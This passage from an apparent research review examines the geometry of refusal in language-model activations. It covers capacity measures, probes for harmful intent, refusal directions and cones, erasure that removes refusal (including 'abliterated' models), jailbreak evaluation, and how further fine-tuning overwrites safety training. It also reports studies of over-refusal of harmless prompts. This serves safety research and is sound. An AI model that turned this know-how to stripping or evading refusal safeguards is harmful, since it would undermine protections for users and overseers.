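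Capacity is harder to interpret when it is measured on tokens within the reply. Once one reply has begun with "I'm sorry" and another with "Sure", their activations differ because the text differs, and this alone makes capacity high. Chun and colleagues avoided this by measuring just before the model wrote the result. For refusal, the equivalent is the last formatting token before the reply. To study later tokens, researchers could give every reply the same opening words.

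Averaging over tokens also changes the clouds. If part of the variation is independent from token to token, averaging eight tokens shrinks that part by a factor of about 2.8. This reduces the measured radius and tends to raise capacity, so results from averaged and single-token activations are not comparable.

### Centring the activations

The choice of origin can change capacity a great deal. For the earlier pair of activations, each 100 units from the origin and 1 unit apart, subtracting their midpoint from both raises capacity from 1.3 to 4.

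The radius, which *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* describes as a ratio of noise to signal, can change even more. For example, two clouds that each have a spread of 1 and a centre 100 units from the origin have a ratio of 0.01. If their centres are only 1 unit apart, subtracting the midpoint leaves each centre 0.5 units from the origin and raises the ratio to 2. The original ratio was small only because the "signal" consisted almost entirely of a component that the clouds share.

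For two clouds, the natural choice is to subtract the midpoint between their mean activations. The overall mean works less well when one cloud has more points, because it lies closer to that cloud. Researchers should compute the midpoint from ordinary prompts and keep it fixed for jailbreaks, since recomputing it for each jailbreak would remove part of the shift they want to detect.

Once the origin is fixed, N_crit depends only on the direction of each activation from it. Stretching or shrinking individual activations leaves N_crit unchanged but can alter the radius and the margin. Researchers should therefore report the margin separately, in keeping with Prediction 3.

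### Sample sizes and controls

Because N_crit tends to grow with the sample, every measurement should use the same number of prompts, half of them harmful. Unequal halves would distort the comparison between the two clouds, since the smaller sample can spread in fewer directions. *Sensory cortex plasticity supports auditory social learning*, a study of how animals learn to respond to one sound and not to another, uses a sampling method worth copying. For each recording session, the researchers drew equal numbers of trials for the two sounds, computed the capacity, and averaged the results over 30 such draws. If each harmful prompt is paired with a harmless one, every draw should keep the pairs together.

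The baseline comes from repeating the measurement with shuffled labels. Mamou and colleagues found that shuffling lowered capacity in BERT to near the theoretical value for unstructured points. For refusal, a shuffled N_crit far from half the number of prompts would point to duplicate prompts or a mistake in the code. The baseline also gives results a scale, since an N_crit of 20 is 40% of the shuffled value for 100 prompts but only 8% for 500.

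Shuffling cannot show whether the structure came from refusal training. In an untrained copy of BERT, capacity for visible words was still above the baseline, because different words start with different vectors. A chat model is therefore best compared with its own base model on the same prompts. If capacity is equally high in both, the separation comes from the wording or from general language training.

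Capacity values from different versions of the theory should not be compared directly. The upper limit is 2 for many clouds with random labels. Cohen, Chung and colleagues (2020) also give this limit in *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks*. For two clouds with fixed labels, GLUE allows values up to 4.

### Testing against held-out attacks

Testing whether capacity predicts robustness requires new attacks. Researchers could adapt the design Chou and colleagues used for images to compare models with similar refusal rates on ordinary requests. They would record their predictions, then run attacks that were not used to choose the layer, token or centre.

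Tests of whether a measure predicts jailbreak success should hold out whole types of attack, such as role-play or translation, and not just individual prompts. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2026) reports that a vector extracted from one class of jailbreaks made other, quite different classes less effective, which suggests that the classes may share a mechanism. Even then, a measure that predicts success for a held-out type may still fail on an attack that works through a different mechanism.

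Each type of attack also needs its own capacity measurement, with that attack's wrapper text added to the harmless prompts too. Pooling several types into one harmful cloud makes the cloud wider and spreads it in more directions. If pooling raised *R* from 1 to 2 and *D* from 10 to 20, with Ψ constant at 0.9, N_crit would rise from 11 to 36 and capacity would fall by more than two thirds. A reader might conclude that the attacks had hidden the harm, even if each type alone had left the harmful and harmless clouds as separable as before.

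## How far apart harmful and harmless requests lie

Several researchers have measured how far apart the two clouds lie when nobody is attacking the model, using measures other than capacity. Most report near-perfect separation, but they usually drew the harmful and harmless requests from different datasets, so it is less clear how much of the separation is due to harm.

### A direction for harmful intent

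The widest survey is *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, which covers 12 small models from four families: Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3. Each family supplied a base model, an instruction-tuned version and an "abliterated" copy, whose weights someone had edited to remove refusal. The study fitted a direction to 100 harmful instructions from AdvBench, a standard collection, and 100 ordinary ones from Alpaca. It then scored other requests by how far their activations lay along that direction. These are the averages over the 12 models:

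| Direction | AUROC | Harmful requests caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised to rank harmful above harmless | 0.982 | 80% |
| Difference between the class means | 0.975 | 71% |
| Random | 0.64 | 3% |

Fifty examples per class were enough to estimate the difference between means, while the optimised direction kept improving up to 100. Directions fitted on AdvBench also separated harmful requests in HarmBench and JailbreakBench from Alpaca requests, with an AUROC of about 0.96. The AUROC of the optimised direction varied by at most 0.013 between the three versions of a model, so the separation already existed in the base models and was not created by refusal training.

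If the scores of both classes follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.982 means that the class averages lie about 3.0 standard deviations apart along the fitted direction. Under the same assumption, a detector with 1% false alarms would catch 74% of harmful requests, not far from the measured 80%. The classes still overlap enough that a threshold halfway between their averages would misclassify about 7% of requests. Capacity theory requires separation without error, which takes more than this one direction.

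The random directions are the study's closest equivalent to GLUE's random projections, since each is a projection onto a single dimension. None came close to separating the classes, so N_crit must be above 1, but the figures don't show how far above.

### The direction depends on how the activations are read

The study's main results used max-pooling, which takes the highest value of each activation coordinate across all tokens in the prompt. The study also used the activation at the last token of the chat-formatted prompt, the position from which Arditi and colleagues derived their refusal direction. At the same layer of the same model, the two methods gave directions about 73 degrees apart.

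The directions that the paper calls near-orthogonal still overlap somewhat. The cosine of 73 degrees is 0.29, about ten times the typical value for two random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions. Each direction also separated the classes well under the other method, with AUROCs between 0.91 and 0.99. Some difference was to be expected, because max-pooling builds a vector that need not match the activation at any one token. Even so, the finding is a reason not to assume that a model has a single harm direction.

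The study also tested whether the information about harm lies along one direction or many by erasing the difference between the class means from the activations and fitting a new direction to what remained. In the four instruction-tuned models, the average AUROC fell to 0.60 with max-pooling and 0.78 at the last token. But erasing the last-token direction from max-pooled activations changed the AUROC by no more than 0.02.

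The first result suggests that each method finds one concentrated signal, but the drops may be exaggerated because the optimiser normally starts from the difference between the class means, which the erasure has just cancelled. The results also look unstable, since two tables that appear to describe the same last-token test on Llama-3.2-1B give 0.81 and 0.60.

### A compact cloud and a full stop

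Before running the 12-model study, Llorente-Saguer (2026) built a detector that needs no harmful examples, described in *The Geometry of Harmful Intent*. It uses the direction in which the last-token activations of 200 Alpaca prompts varied most. The detector measures the angle between this direction and a new prompt's activation, and flags the prompt if the angle is unusually large or small. Llorente-Saguer tested it on the base, instruction-tuned and abliterated versions of one Qwen3.5 model and one Qwen2.5 model.

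The detector separated AdvBench from Alpaca with an AUROC between 0.937 and 0.964. Against XSTest's harmless prompts that sound aggressive, the AUROC was 1.000 in all six models. The angles of harmful prompts varied less than those of ordinary prompts, with a standard deviation of 2 to 3 degrees compared with 10 to 16. Harmful prompts had larger angles than ordinary ones in Qwen3.5 but smaller angles in Qwen2.5.

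Llorente-Saguer suspects that the harmful cloud's apparent compactness comes from a narrow sentence template shared by the AdvBench prompts. The later 12-model study points to punctuation as an even simpler explanation. In the copies of the datasets it used, every AdvBench prompt ended in a full stop, while almost no Alpaca prompts and no XSTest prompts ended in punctuation. A classifier that used only the final punctuation mark reached an AUROC above 0.99. The later study removed these marks before measuring anything, but the earlier paper doesn't describe doing so.

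If the punctuation was still there, every harmful prompt ended in the same token, a full stop, while the harmless prompts ended in many different words. Activations at identical tokens tend to be similar, so punctuation could account for both the compact cloud and the perfect score on XSTest. The later study also tested a detector similar to the angular one on the same two families without the punctuation, and its AUROC was only 0.60 to 0.77. That detector also used max-pooling and a slightly different reference direction, so punctuation may not be the whole explanation.

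Even without this problem, the angular spread would be weak evidence about the effective radius. Activations can all lie at the same angle to one direction and still be far apart, like points around the rim of a cone. When Llorente-Saguer instead measured angles from a direction fitted to harmful prompts, the harmful activations appeared diffuse.

### One direction for 55 kinds of harm

A single cloud of harmful requests may consist of many smaller clouds. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained a separate probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for each of 55 categories of harm, such as employment scams, weapons and racial hate. They trained each probe on ten harmful prompts and ten Alpaca prompts, using every token as an example, and the probes averaged about 90% test accuracy.

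The 55 probes were nearly interchangeable. At every layer but one, a single direction accounted for 95% of the combined squared length of their weight vectors. If the vectors were equally long and separated by equal angles, those angles would be only about 18 degrees. Shah and colleagues conclude that harmfulness occupies a subspace of very low rank.

Another explanation is that all the probes used Alpaca as their harmless class. Any difference between the harm dataset and Alpaca would then appear in every probe, even if it had nothing to do with harm. The words that scored highest on the weapons probe at one layer included "terrorism", but also "the", "Halifax" and "spokesman". Comparing each category with harmless prompts on the same topic would show how much of the shared direction is about harm.

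Shah and colleagues erased each probe's direction and could still train new, highly accurate probes. This seems to conflict with the sharp drops in the 12-model study, but it is weak evidence that the model represents harm in several ways. With so few prompts and thousands of dimensions, many directions will separate the examples.

The low rank also doesn't indicate the clouds' effective dimension, because it is a property of the readouts. In the earlier example of two balls that spread parallel to a hyperplane, one readout direction was enough to separate them, yet N_crit was about 96.

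### Wording, topic and dataset origin

Differences in topic could produce much of the separation between harmful and harmless requests. In *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) found that texts from six scientific topics were linearly separable by topic in the 11 models they examined, especially in deeper layers. If topics are separable, two datasets with different mixtures of topics will be partly separable too, even if neither contains harmful requests.

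Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested these explanations most directly in *False Sense of Security*. They first reproduced the usual result by training probes on the last-layer activations of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the training datasets. They then trained a naive Bayes classifier that used only counts of words and short phrases, not the model's activations. Its accuracy was between 84% and 100%, and above 95% for most pairs of datasets.

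As a matched control, GPT-4o replaced the harmful words in each request with harmless ones while keeping the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe that detects harm should classify these altered requests as harmless, but the probes flagged between 63% and 92% of them. On a test with equal numbers of original and altered requests, their accuracy would be between 53% and 69%, compared with 50% for guessing.

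When GPT-4o reworded the altered requests in a different sentence pattern, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes rely on instructional phrasing and trigger words. The rewording may also have brought the requests closer to the style of Alpaca, whose instructions are machine-written.

These results show that a probe fitted on mismatched datasets mostly learns the mismatch. The activations may still contain information about harm. Wang and colleagues never fitted a probe to distinguish the original requests from their altered versions, and a direction that does so might exist but go unnoticed because the differences in phrasing are larger. When asked whether prompts were safe, the models judged 96.5% to 100% of them correctly, although that test did not include the altered requests.

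Results on XSTest conflict. Wang and colleagues' probes flagged 40% to 80% of its harmless prompts. In the 12-model study, the average AUROC for separating harmful requests from XSTest prompts was at least 0.975, and for AdvBench it was higher against XSTest than against Alpaca. Differences in how the two studies read the activations may explain part of the gap. XSTest controls for alarming words better than for phrasing. Its prompts are largely questions, while AdvBench consists of instructions, so grammatical form could have helped separate them.

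Researchers still use mismatched datasets. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) derives its refusal direction from 450 AdvBench and 450 Alpaca prompts. *Skin-Deep* (2026) combines three harmful and two harmless datasets and matches the prompts by number of tokens. This removes length as a cue and reduces the effect of any one dataset's quirks, but the harmful and harmless prompts still come from separate sources.

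### The case for a nonlinear structure

The studies discussed so far all looked for linear structure. *Refusal Behavior in Large Language Models* argues that refusal is nonlinear and differs between architectures. It compresses the activations of six small models with three methods. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the directions of greatest variance. t-SNE and UMAP are nonlinear and are designed to keep neighbouring points together.

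Each result's score is the average distance within a class minus the average distance between classes, scaled so that 0 means complete overlap and −1 means very strong separation. The best scores were −0.40 to −0.51 for PCA, −0.60 to −0.73 for t-SNE and −0.65 to −0.89 for UMAP. Because the nonlinear methods, t-SNE and UMAP, separated the classes better than PCA, the paper infers that refusal must have a nonlinear structure.

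The inference does not follow, because PCA does not use the labels. Suppose two clouds each have a standard deviation of 10 in two directions and 0.1 in a third, and their centres lie 2 apart along the third. A two-dimensional PCA map would show complete overlap, although a linear readout of the third direction would make almost no mistakes. Real models may have a similar geometry. In the 12-model study, the harm direction was on average 82 degrees from the direction of greatest variance among harmless prompts.

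The scores for t-SNE and UMAP have the opposite problem. Both methods tend to turn groups of neighbours into compact clusters, whether a flat or a curved boundary divides the groups. They also distort distances, so a score based on distances reflects the map more than the original clouds.

A fair test would compare linear and nonlinear classifiers on the full activations. Wang and colleagues did this for a Gemma model, and a small neural network only matched the linear probes' 99.0% accuracy on familiar data, so a linear readout already separates the usual datasets about as well as any classifier can. The network did somewhat better on the reworded harmless requests (90% compared with 83%), so some nonlinear structure may exist.

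The claim that models differ has more support. On the PCA maps, separation peaked early in the Qwen2 models and late in the Llama models. In one Qwen2 model it peaked in the first layer. This suggests that the separation reflects vocabulary more than refusal, especially since the study labelled prompts by dataset rather than by the model's response.

The 12-model study found a clearer difference between families. In three of them, instruction tuning rotated the harm direction by 17 to 39 degrees, and the base model's direction still detected harmful requests almost as well as before. In Gemma-3, the direction rotated by 73 degrees, and the base model's direction caught only 18% of harmful requests at a 1% false-alarm rate, compared with 75% for a direction fitted to the tuned model. Harmful and harmless requests were still linearly separable in Gemma-3, but along a different direction.

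### What the measurements say about radius and dimension

None of these studies reports the effective radius or dimension of a harmful cloud, and several use similar words for other quantities. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (2025), for example, treats the tokens of a single prompt as a cloud and estimates its dimension at each layer. A probe on these estimates identified malicious prompts with 90% to 95% accuracy. This dimension describes the variety of tokens within one request, so it differs from *D*, which describes the variety of requests within a class.

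The LessWrong post *why residual streams are the wrong place to probe for safety* measures the distance between the two class centres as 1 minus their cosine. It reports that this distance was two to six times as large in the MLP output as in the residual stream. In the theory of Wakhloo and colleagues, the distance corresponds to 1 − ψ, where ψ is the correlation between centres. A sixfold increase would then have the same effect as shrinking the clouds by a factor of about 2.4, if nothing else changed. But the clouds' spread may well have changed too, and the post's measure ignores it. The measure also depends on the choice of origin.

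| Published measure | What it describes | Relation to capacity theory |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC along a fitted direction (12-model study) | How well one readout ranks requests | Centre distance relative to the spread in that direction |
| Angular spread (Llorente-Saguer) | Variation in one coordinate | A rough lower limit on a cloud's overall spread |
| Rank of the probe weights (Shah and colleagues) | Similarity of 55 readouts | None |
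| Separation on t-SNE and UMAP maps (*Refusal Behavior in Large Language Models*) | Distances after distortion | None |
| 1 minus the cosine between centres (LessWrong post) | Alignment of the two centres | Centre correlation, but dependent on the origin |
| Intrinsic dimension of a prompt | Spread of the tokens in one request | None |

The participation ratio comes closer to *D*, because researchers can compute it for a whole class, but it is a reasonable stand-in only when the clouds are small. As the ellipsoid described earlier grows, its participation ratio stays at about 14, while *D* rises from about 14 towards 200.

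### Predictions 1 and 2

The first half of Prediction 1, that probes will be almost perfect at many layers, holds on the usual datasets. Wang and colleagues found accuracies of 94% to 98% at the first layer and above 99% at the middle and last layers. In three of the four families in the 12-model study, AUROC exceeded 0.92 from the early layers onward.

Qwen2.5 was the exception. With max-pooling, its AUROC fell below 0.80 in layers 2 to 20. A score based on each activation's angle stayed above 0.95 in the same layers, so the information was present, but variation in activation length had apparently obscured it. N_crit also ignores length once the origin is fixed, so it might not rise in these layers even though the ordinary readout does poorly.

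Nobody has tested the second half of the prediction, that N_crit differs between layers where probes are equally good. Some evidence from comparing models, rather than layers, suggests that scores near the ceiling can hide real differences. The optimised directions in the 12-model study all had AUROCs of 0.97 or more, but at a 1% false-alarm rate they caught from 71% to 89% of harmful requests.

Prediction 2 also remains untested, because no study has measured both the size of the clouds and N_crit. The PCA maps seem to support it. As prompts passed through the layers of Qwen2, the classes became more compact while the distance between them stayed about the same, and separation remained strong. In Bloom, another model family, the classes spread out in the later layers and separation weakened. But the study calculates its separation score from these distances, so some of the agreement follows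 from how the score is defined.

The angular study shows no sign that refusal training, one possible cause of more compact clouds, had that effect. The spread of harmful angles was 0.034 radians in both base models, and 0.030 and 0.035 in their instruction-tuned versions. But if those values mostly reflect the full stop that the prompts share, training could hardly have changed them.

Chat formatting did improve separation. In the four instruction-tuned models of the 12-model study, AUROC at the last token rose from 0.972 for raw prompts to 0.993 for formatted ones. Under the bell-curve assumption, the distance between the class averages grew from about 2.7 to 3.5 standard deviations. This fits the suggestion under Prediction 2 that the harmful cloud is most compact just before the reply, but AUROC would also rise if the clouds stayed the same size and their centres moved apart.

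## Experiments that alter refusal or its training

A direction can separate harmful from harmless requests without causing the model to refuse. To find what causes refusal, researchers change a model's activations and observe its behaviour, or change its training and see how the activations respond. They often report the result as a number of dimensions, which can mean two different things.

### The cloud and the mechanism

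The dimension of the harmful cloud is the number of directions in which harmful requests differ from one another. The dimension of the mechanism is the number of directions someone has to control to switch refusal on or off.

Refusal can survive an erasure when N_crit is low and be lost to one when N_crit is high. Suppose every harmful request has nearly the same activation, (1, 1, 1), every harmless one is near (−1, −1, −1), and the model refuses if any of the three numbers is positive. Each cloud is practically a point and N_crit is about 0.5, but erasing any one or two of the numbers leaves refusal intact. In the earlier example of two balls on either side of a hyperplane, N_crit is about 96, but if refusal depends only on the distance from the hyperplane, erasing that one direction ends it.

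Capacity theory describes the clouds of activations, but it can't be used to work out how many directions a model's later layers use. A count of refusal directions therefore neither confirms nor contradicts a value of *D*.

*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) compares a model's activations on harmful requests it refused with those on harmless requests it refused by mistake. Explaining 80% of the variance took substantially more principal components for the mistaken refusals. The paper suggests that removing only a few directions may therefore miss the over-refusal signal. That may be true, but the variance shows only that the wrongly refused requests are a more varied group. The mechanism that rejects them could still depend on a single direction.

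### How many directions control refusal

Adding the single direction that Arditi and colleagues erased in 2024 had the opposite effect, making their 13 chat models refuse harmless requests. Later work has mostly confirmed the result and complicated its interpretation.

*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct follow-up. They define a behaviour's steering dimensionality as the smallest number of directions that reliably both induces and suppresses it, with little further gain from adding more. They tested one, two, three and five directions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The steering dimensionality of refusing harmful requests was one, although three extraction methods gave distinct directions that worked about equally well.

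The same models behaved differently when instructed to refuse everything, including a question about nuclear fission. Even five directions didn't reliably control this kind of refusal. That doesn't establish that its mechanism has more than five dimensions, because poorly chosen directions would give the same result. The directions came from written refusals and written answers, rather than from harmful and harmless prompts.

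Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 kinds of non-compliance, from refusals of hate speech to replies that a question is too incomplete to answer. In Gemma-2-9B-IT, the directions for two different kinds typically had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6. Yet adding any of these directions made the model refuse more harmful requests and more harmless ones, and the trade-off between the two was nearly the same for every direction. The directions differed in the style of refusal they produced.

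Geometry makes this less surprising. If every pair of the 11 directions has a cosine of 0.5, each direction can be the sum of a shared component and an equally large component of its own. Each then lies 45 degrees from the shared direction, so a push along any of them also moves about 71% as far along the shared direction. Some of the sharing may be an artefact, since ten of the 11 directions used the same pool of harmless prompts for comparison.

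Erasing directions had less uniform effects. When Joad and colleagues erased the direction for safety refusals, those refusals fell sharply, but the model still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete, unanswerable, beyond its abilities or addressed to it as if it were human. Erasing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds of refusal reduced refusal broadly. So a single direction can be enough to control refusal without being its only cause.

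### Cones of refusal directions

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used optimisation to look for additional refusal directions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. In every model they tested, they found what they call concept cones, with up to five dimensions. A cone consists of every combination of a few perpendicular directions with weights of zero or more, and every direction inside a refusal cone affects refusal. The directions became less reliable as the cones gained dimensions, but reliability fell more slowly in larger models, which have more dimensions available.

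A single linear readout can produce a five-dimensional cone of refusal directions, so such a cone does not show that the mechanism has five dimensions. Suppose refusal depends on one weight vector, and five perpendicular directions whose span contains that vector all make the same angle with it. Each has a cosine of 1/√5, or about 0.45, with the vector. Every direction in the cone between them has a cosine at least that large, so a push along it raises the refusal score at least about 45% as much as an equal push along the weight vector.

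Erasing a direction is a harder test than adding one. If an activation lies exactly along the weight vector, erasing one of the five directions lowers its score by only 20%. Wollschläger and colleagues required their directions to work both when added and when erased, which a single readout explains less easily. A 20% loss could still push the score below the threshold if the request was already close to it.

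To distinguish one mechanism from several, Wollschläger and colleagues had to decide when two directions are independent. Perpendicular directions can still be dependent, because erasing one leaves an activation's component along the other unchanged only at the layer where the erasure happens. Suppose a later layer turns (*a*, *b*) into (*a*, *a* + *b*), so an activation of (2, 1) becomes (2, 3). If someone erases *a* before that layer, the activation becomes (0, 1) and the layer leaves it at (0, 1), so the second number is 1 instead of 3. They observed this kind of interference in real models, where erasing either direction affected the other.

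They therefore introduced a stricter criterion, representational independence, which requires that erasing either direction leave the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer under study. Several directions came close to meeting it and still affected refusal far more than random directions did. In Gemma 2 2B, erasing more of them together suppressed more refusals, as one would expect of separate mechanisms, but it took four to suppress more than the single direction from the older method.

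That pattern suggests one dominant route to refusal and several weaker ones. The number of routes is uncertain, because the researchers optimised every direction towards the same sample answers, which may have made the directions more alike, and because their search could have missed others. The weakness of random directions is also consistent with Prediction 3.

### Recognising harm and refusing

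Some of these directions may control whether the model represents a request as harmful, while others control only the reply. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* compares activations at two places in the prompt. At the last token of the user's request, activations cluster by whether the request is harmful. At the last formatting token, they cluster by whether the model refuses, so activations for a harmful request that the model answers fall among those for harmless requests.

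This affects any measurement of capacity. At the last formatting token, a few harmful requests that the model is about to answer could make it difficult or impossible to separate harmful from harmless requests without error, even if the two are well separated a few tokens earlier.

Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusal rates alone don't distinguish the two. To create a test in which the directions should have opposite effects, the researchers followed each harmless request with a question asking whether it could cause harm, and had the model reply "Certainly" or "No". Pushing activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

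The first result is stronger, because a harmfulness direction that merely promoted refusal should not have produced "Certainly". The second is ambiguous, as a reader pointed out in the comments on the researchers' summary. "No" is the correct answer about a harmless request, but a push towards refusal might also promote that kind of word. The researchers replied that the refusal direction seems to elicit refusal words more than a considered decision to decline. If so, an unchanged "No" is weak evidence that the model's judgement stayed the same.

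A recurrent-depth model passes its activations through the same block of layers several times before it answers. In *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) found that a linear probe could detect harmful requests early in this process, with an AUROC of 0.967 compared with 0.986 at the end, but the tendency to refuse developed later. If the probe's scores follow bell curves of equal width, the class averages were already 2.6 standard deviations apart at the early stage, compared with 3.1 at the end.

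In Chun and colleagues' terms, the model had retained the information at the early stage. Measuring capacity there would show whether the information was also ready for use.

Training can strengthen the connection between recognising harm and refusing. Azizi and colleagues improved refusal at the earlier stages by including those stages in safety training. *HARC* fine-tunes ordinary models to couple the harmfulness and refusal directions in both the prompt and the reply. It reports better safety with no loss of general ability.

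### The case against a safety subspace

In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) studied five Llama and Qwen models and found no set of directions specific to safety. This seems to contradict much of the above.

Most of their experiments concern the models' weights. They identified the main directions in which safety training had changed the weights, then trained the models further on a mixture of maths problems and harmful examples. Filtering those directions out of the new training reduced both harmfulness and the gain in maths ability. If harmful training and safety training acted on a shared safety mechanism, the weight changes from harmful training should have overlapped most with those from safety training, but they did not. These results are good evidence against defences that try to protect safety by blocking changes to part of the weights.

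The experiment on activations by Ponkshe and colleagues supports a narrower conclusion than their claim that safety is not linearly separable. They collected 5,000 maths prompts and 5,000 prompts from each of two harmful datasets, found the directions that accounted for most of each set's activations, and measured how much these directions overlapped. The two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with the maths prompts.

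Overlap of this kind does not show whether harmful and harmless requests are separable. The two balls described earlier spread in the same 100 directions, and a hyperplane still separates them. Sharing directions even makes separation easier for the randomly labelled spheres that Wakhloo and colleagues analysed. The finding fits a model in which harmful and harmless requests vary in similar ways but differ by a shift along a direction that accounts for little of the variance. Studies of the harm direction describe roughly this arrangement.

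### Repeated openings and stable rank

Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, traces refusal's heavy dependence on one direction to the sample answers used in training, many of which begin with the same words.

Training a model to begin its answer with "I" pushes its activation in the direction that makes "I" more likely. If every refusal in the training set begins that way, every harmful request receives nearly the same push, whereas refusals that begin with different words produce pushes in different directions.

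Labunets measures concentration by stable rank. For a table of numbers with one row per request, this is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest of them:

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

The singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on measure how much of the table lies along each of its main directions, in descending order. The stable rank is 1 if all rows are identical and *k* if they divide equally among *k* perpendicular directions. For the opening words themselves, it equals 1 divided by the share of the most common word. For example, eighty refusals have a stable rank of 1 if they all begin with "I" and 16 if they divide equally among 16 openings.

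The experiments used OLMo-2-0425-1B-Instruct, a small open model. In the most controlled experiment, Labunets trained copies to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions with between 1 and 16 different openings, and compared the copies once each reached a refusal rate of about 60%. Copies trained on more varied openings had activations of higher stable rank and lost less of their refusal when Labunets erased a single direction.

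In another experiment, Labunets left the model unchanged and compared sets of 80 harmful prompts whose reference refusals had more or fewer different openings. The sets with more openings again had a higher stable rank and lost slightly less refusal. The sets contained different prompts, so they may also have differed in topic, which alone could raise the stable rank.

The published stages of OLMo's training are harder to reconcile with this account. Erasing one direction removed much less refusal after supervised fine-tuning than after the later stages, yet the stable ranks were largely the same throughout. Something other than stable rank must therefore account for the difference. The study tested the removal of only one direction, and refusal spread over several directions may require removing several. Labunets considers varied openings unlikely to be a complete defence.

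Despite its name, stable rank isn't a measure of the harmful cloud's dimension. Labunets computes it after subtracting the average harmless activation from each harmful one, so the distance between the two clouds counts as well as the spread. Let *d* be the distance between the class means and *r* the root-mean-square distance of harmful activations from their own mean. If the cloud spreads at right angles to the line between the means, and by no more than *d* in any one direction, then

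stable rank = (*d*² + *r*²) / *d*² = 1 + (*r*/*d*)²

Under these assumptions, the stable rank does not depend on the number of directions in which the cloud spreads, so it resembles the effective radius *R* more than the dimension *D*. When *r* equals *d*, for example, the stable rank is 2 whether the cloud spreads in 5 directions or 500. Labunets found values of about 1 to 3 on several sets of harmful prompts, which under the same assumptions means a spread of at most 1.4 times the distance between the means.

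According to Prediction 2, wider clouds are harder to separate. If varied openings raise the stable rank by widening the harmful cloud relative to *d*, they may therefore lower capacity while making refusal harder to erase. Developers who trained for high capacity would then make refusal more brittle.

### Why formulaic refusals are easy to overwrite

Repetition also seems to affect how long refusal lasts during further training. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) found in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* that about half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to harmful prompts opened with the same five words, while the most common opening for ordinary prompts accounted for around 1% of answers. The formula for opening words implies that the stable rank of this model's own refusals cannot be much above 2.

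They suspected that a model learns a fixed refusal as a habit with little connection to the content of the request. To check, they trained models to answer harmful prompts with a fixed refusal, with an unrelated fixed sentence, or with a response written for the particular prompt. The models learned both fixed sentences almost perfectly within about 100 training steps. The initial training signal, measured by the length of the gradient, was also similar for the two, at 59 for the refusal and 54 for the unrelated sentence. It was 7 for the prompt-specific responses, which were already close to what the model would have written.

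The main experiment trained three base models on 9,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful prompts, then on 10,000 more harmless ones. The table gives the share of AdvBench prompts that got a harmful answer at each stage. The last column, calculated from these figures, is the number of safe answers after the extra training divided by the number before it.

| Model | Answers to harmful prompts in training | Harmful answers after safety training | Harmful answers after further training | Safe answers remaining |
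|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fixed refusals | 49.3% | 74.8% | 50% |
| | Prompt-specific | 28.8% | 58.7% | 58% |
| Mistral-7B | Fixed refusals | 23.9% | 86.5% | 18% |
| | Prompt-specific | 10.5% | 70.1% | 33% |
| Llama-3-8B | Fixed refusals | 41.9% | 79.8% | 35% |
| | Prompt-specific | 35.1% | 60.6% | 61% |

Prompt-specific answers gave better results than fixed refusals at both stages in all three models, but part of the final advantage was already present at the first stage. In Qwen, the share of harmful answers then rose by 30 percentage points with prompt-specific training and by 26 with fixed refusals. At the end, all of the models gave harmful answers to more than half of the prompts.

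Zhang and colleagues did not measure the harmful clouds, so their results cannot show that compression caused the forgetting. The prompt-specific answers were also longer and more informative than the fixed ones, and the researchers note that their gradient measurements cannot separate these influences.

### Geometric collapse and false refusals

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, connect repetition in safety data with the opposite error, over-refusal. In the responses of three safety datasets, 5% to 15% of two-word sequences were distinct, compared with 21% in general training data. The researchers trained versions of a small Llama model on different data mixtures. As the share of safety data rose from 0% to 40%, false refusals on XSTest rose from 63% to 84%. The 63% is surprisingly high for a version that had seen no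 safety examples at this stage.

They attribute the increase to a "geometric collapse", in which the variance of the activations becomes concentrated in a few directions. But the score they report alongside the false refusals is the cosine between one principal direction of each model and the corresponding direction of the model trained without safety data. This cosine fell from 1.00 to 0.85 over the same range, which means that the direction rotated. Activations can rotate without their variance becoming more concentrated, so the drop doesn't establish a collapse.

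To reduce false refusals, the researchers added a term to the training objective and cut the rate on XSTest by 35 percentage points. This makes the interpretation even harder, because the paper's descriptions of the term conflict. The summary calls it a penalty on concentrated variance, but the published formula rewards the model when a few directions account for more of the variance, and the accompanying explanation agrees with the formula. If the researchers trained with that formula, greater concentration was associated with fewer false refusals.

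The link between more safety data and more false refusals may well be real, and it matches the trade-off that Nguyen and colleagues found. But the study does not show that a more compact harmful cloud causes the increase in false refusals. Its analysis also pools activations from harmful and harmless requests, so it does not estimate *D*.

### Fewer dimensions inside the model

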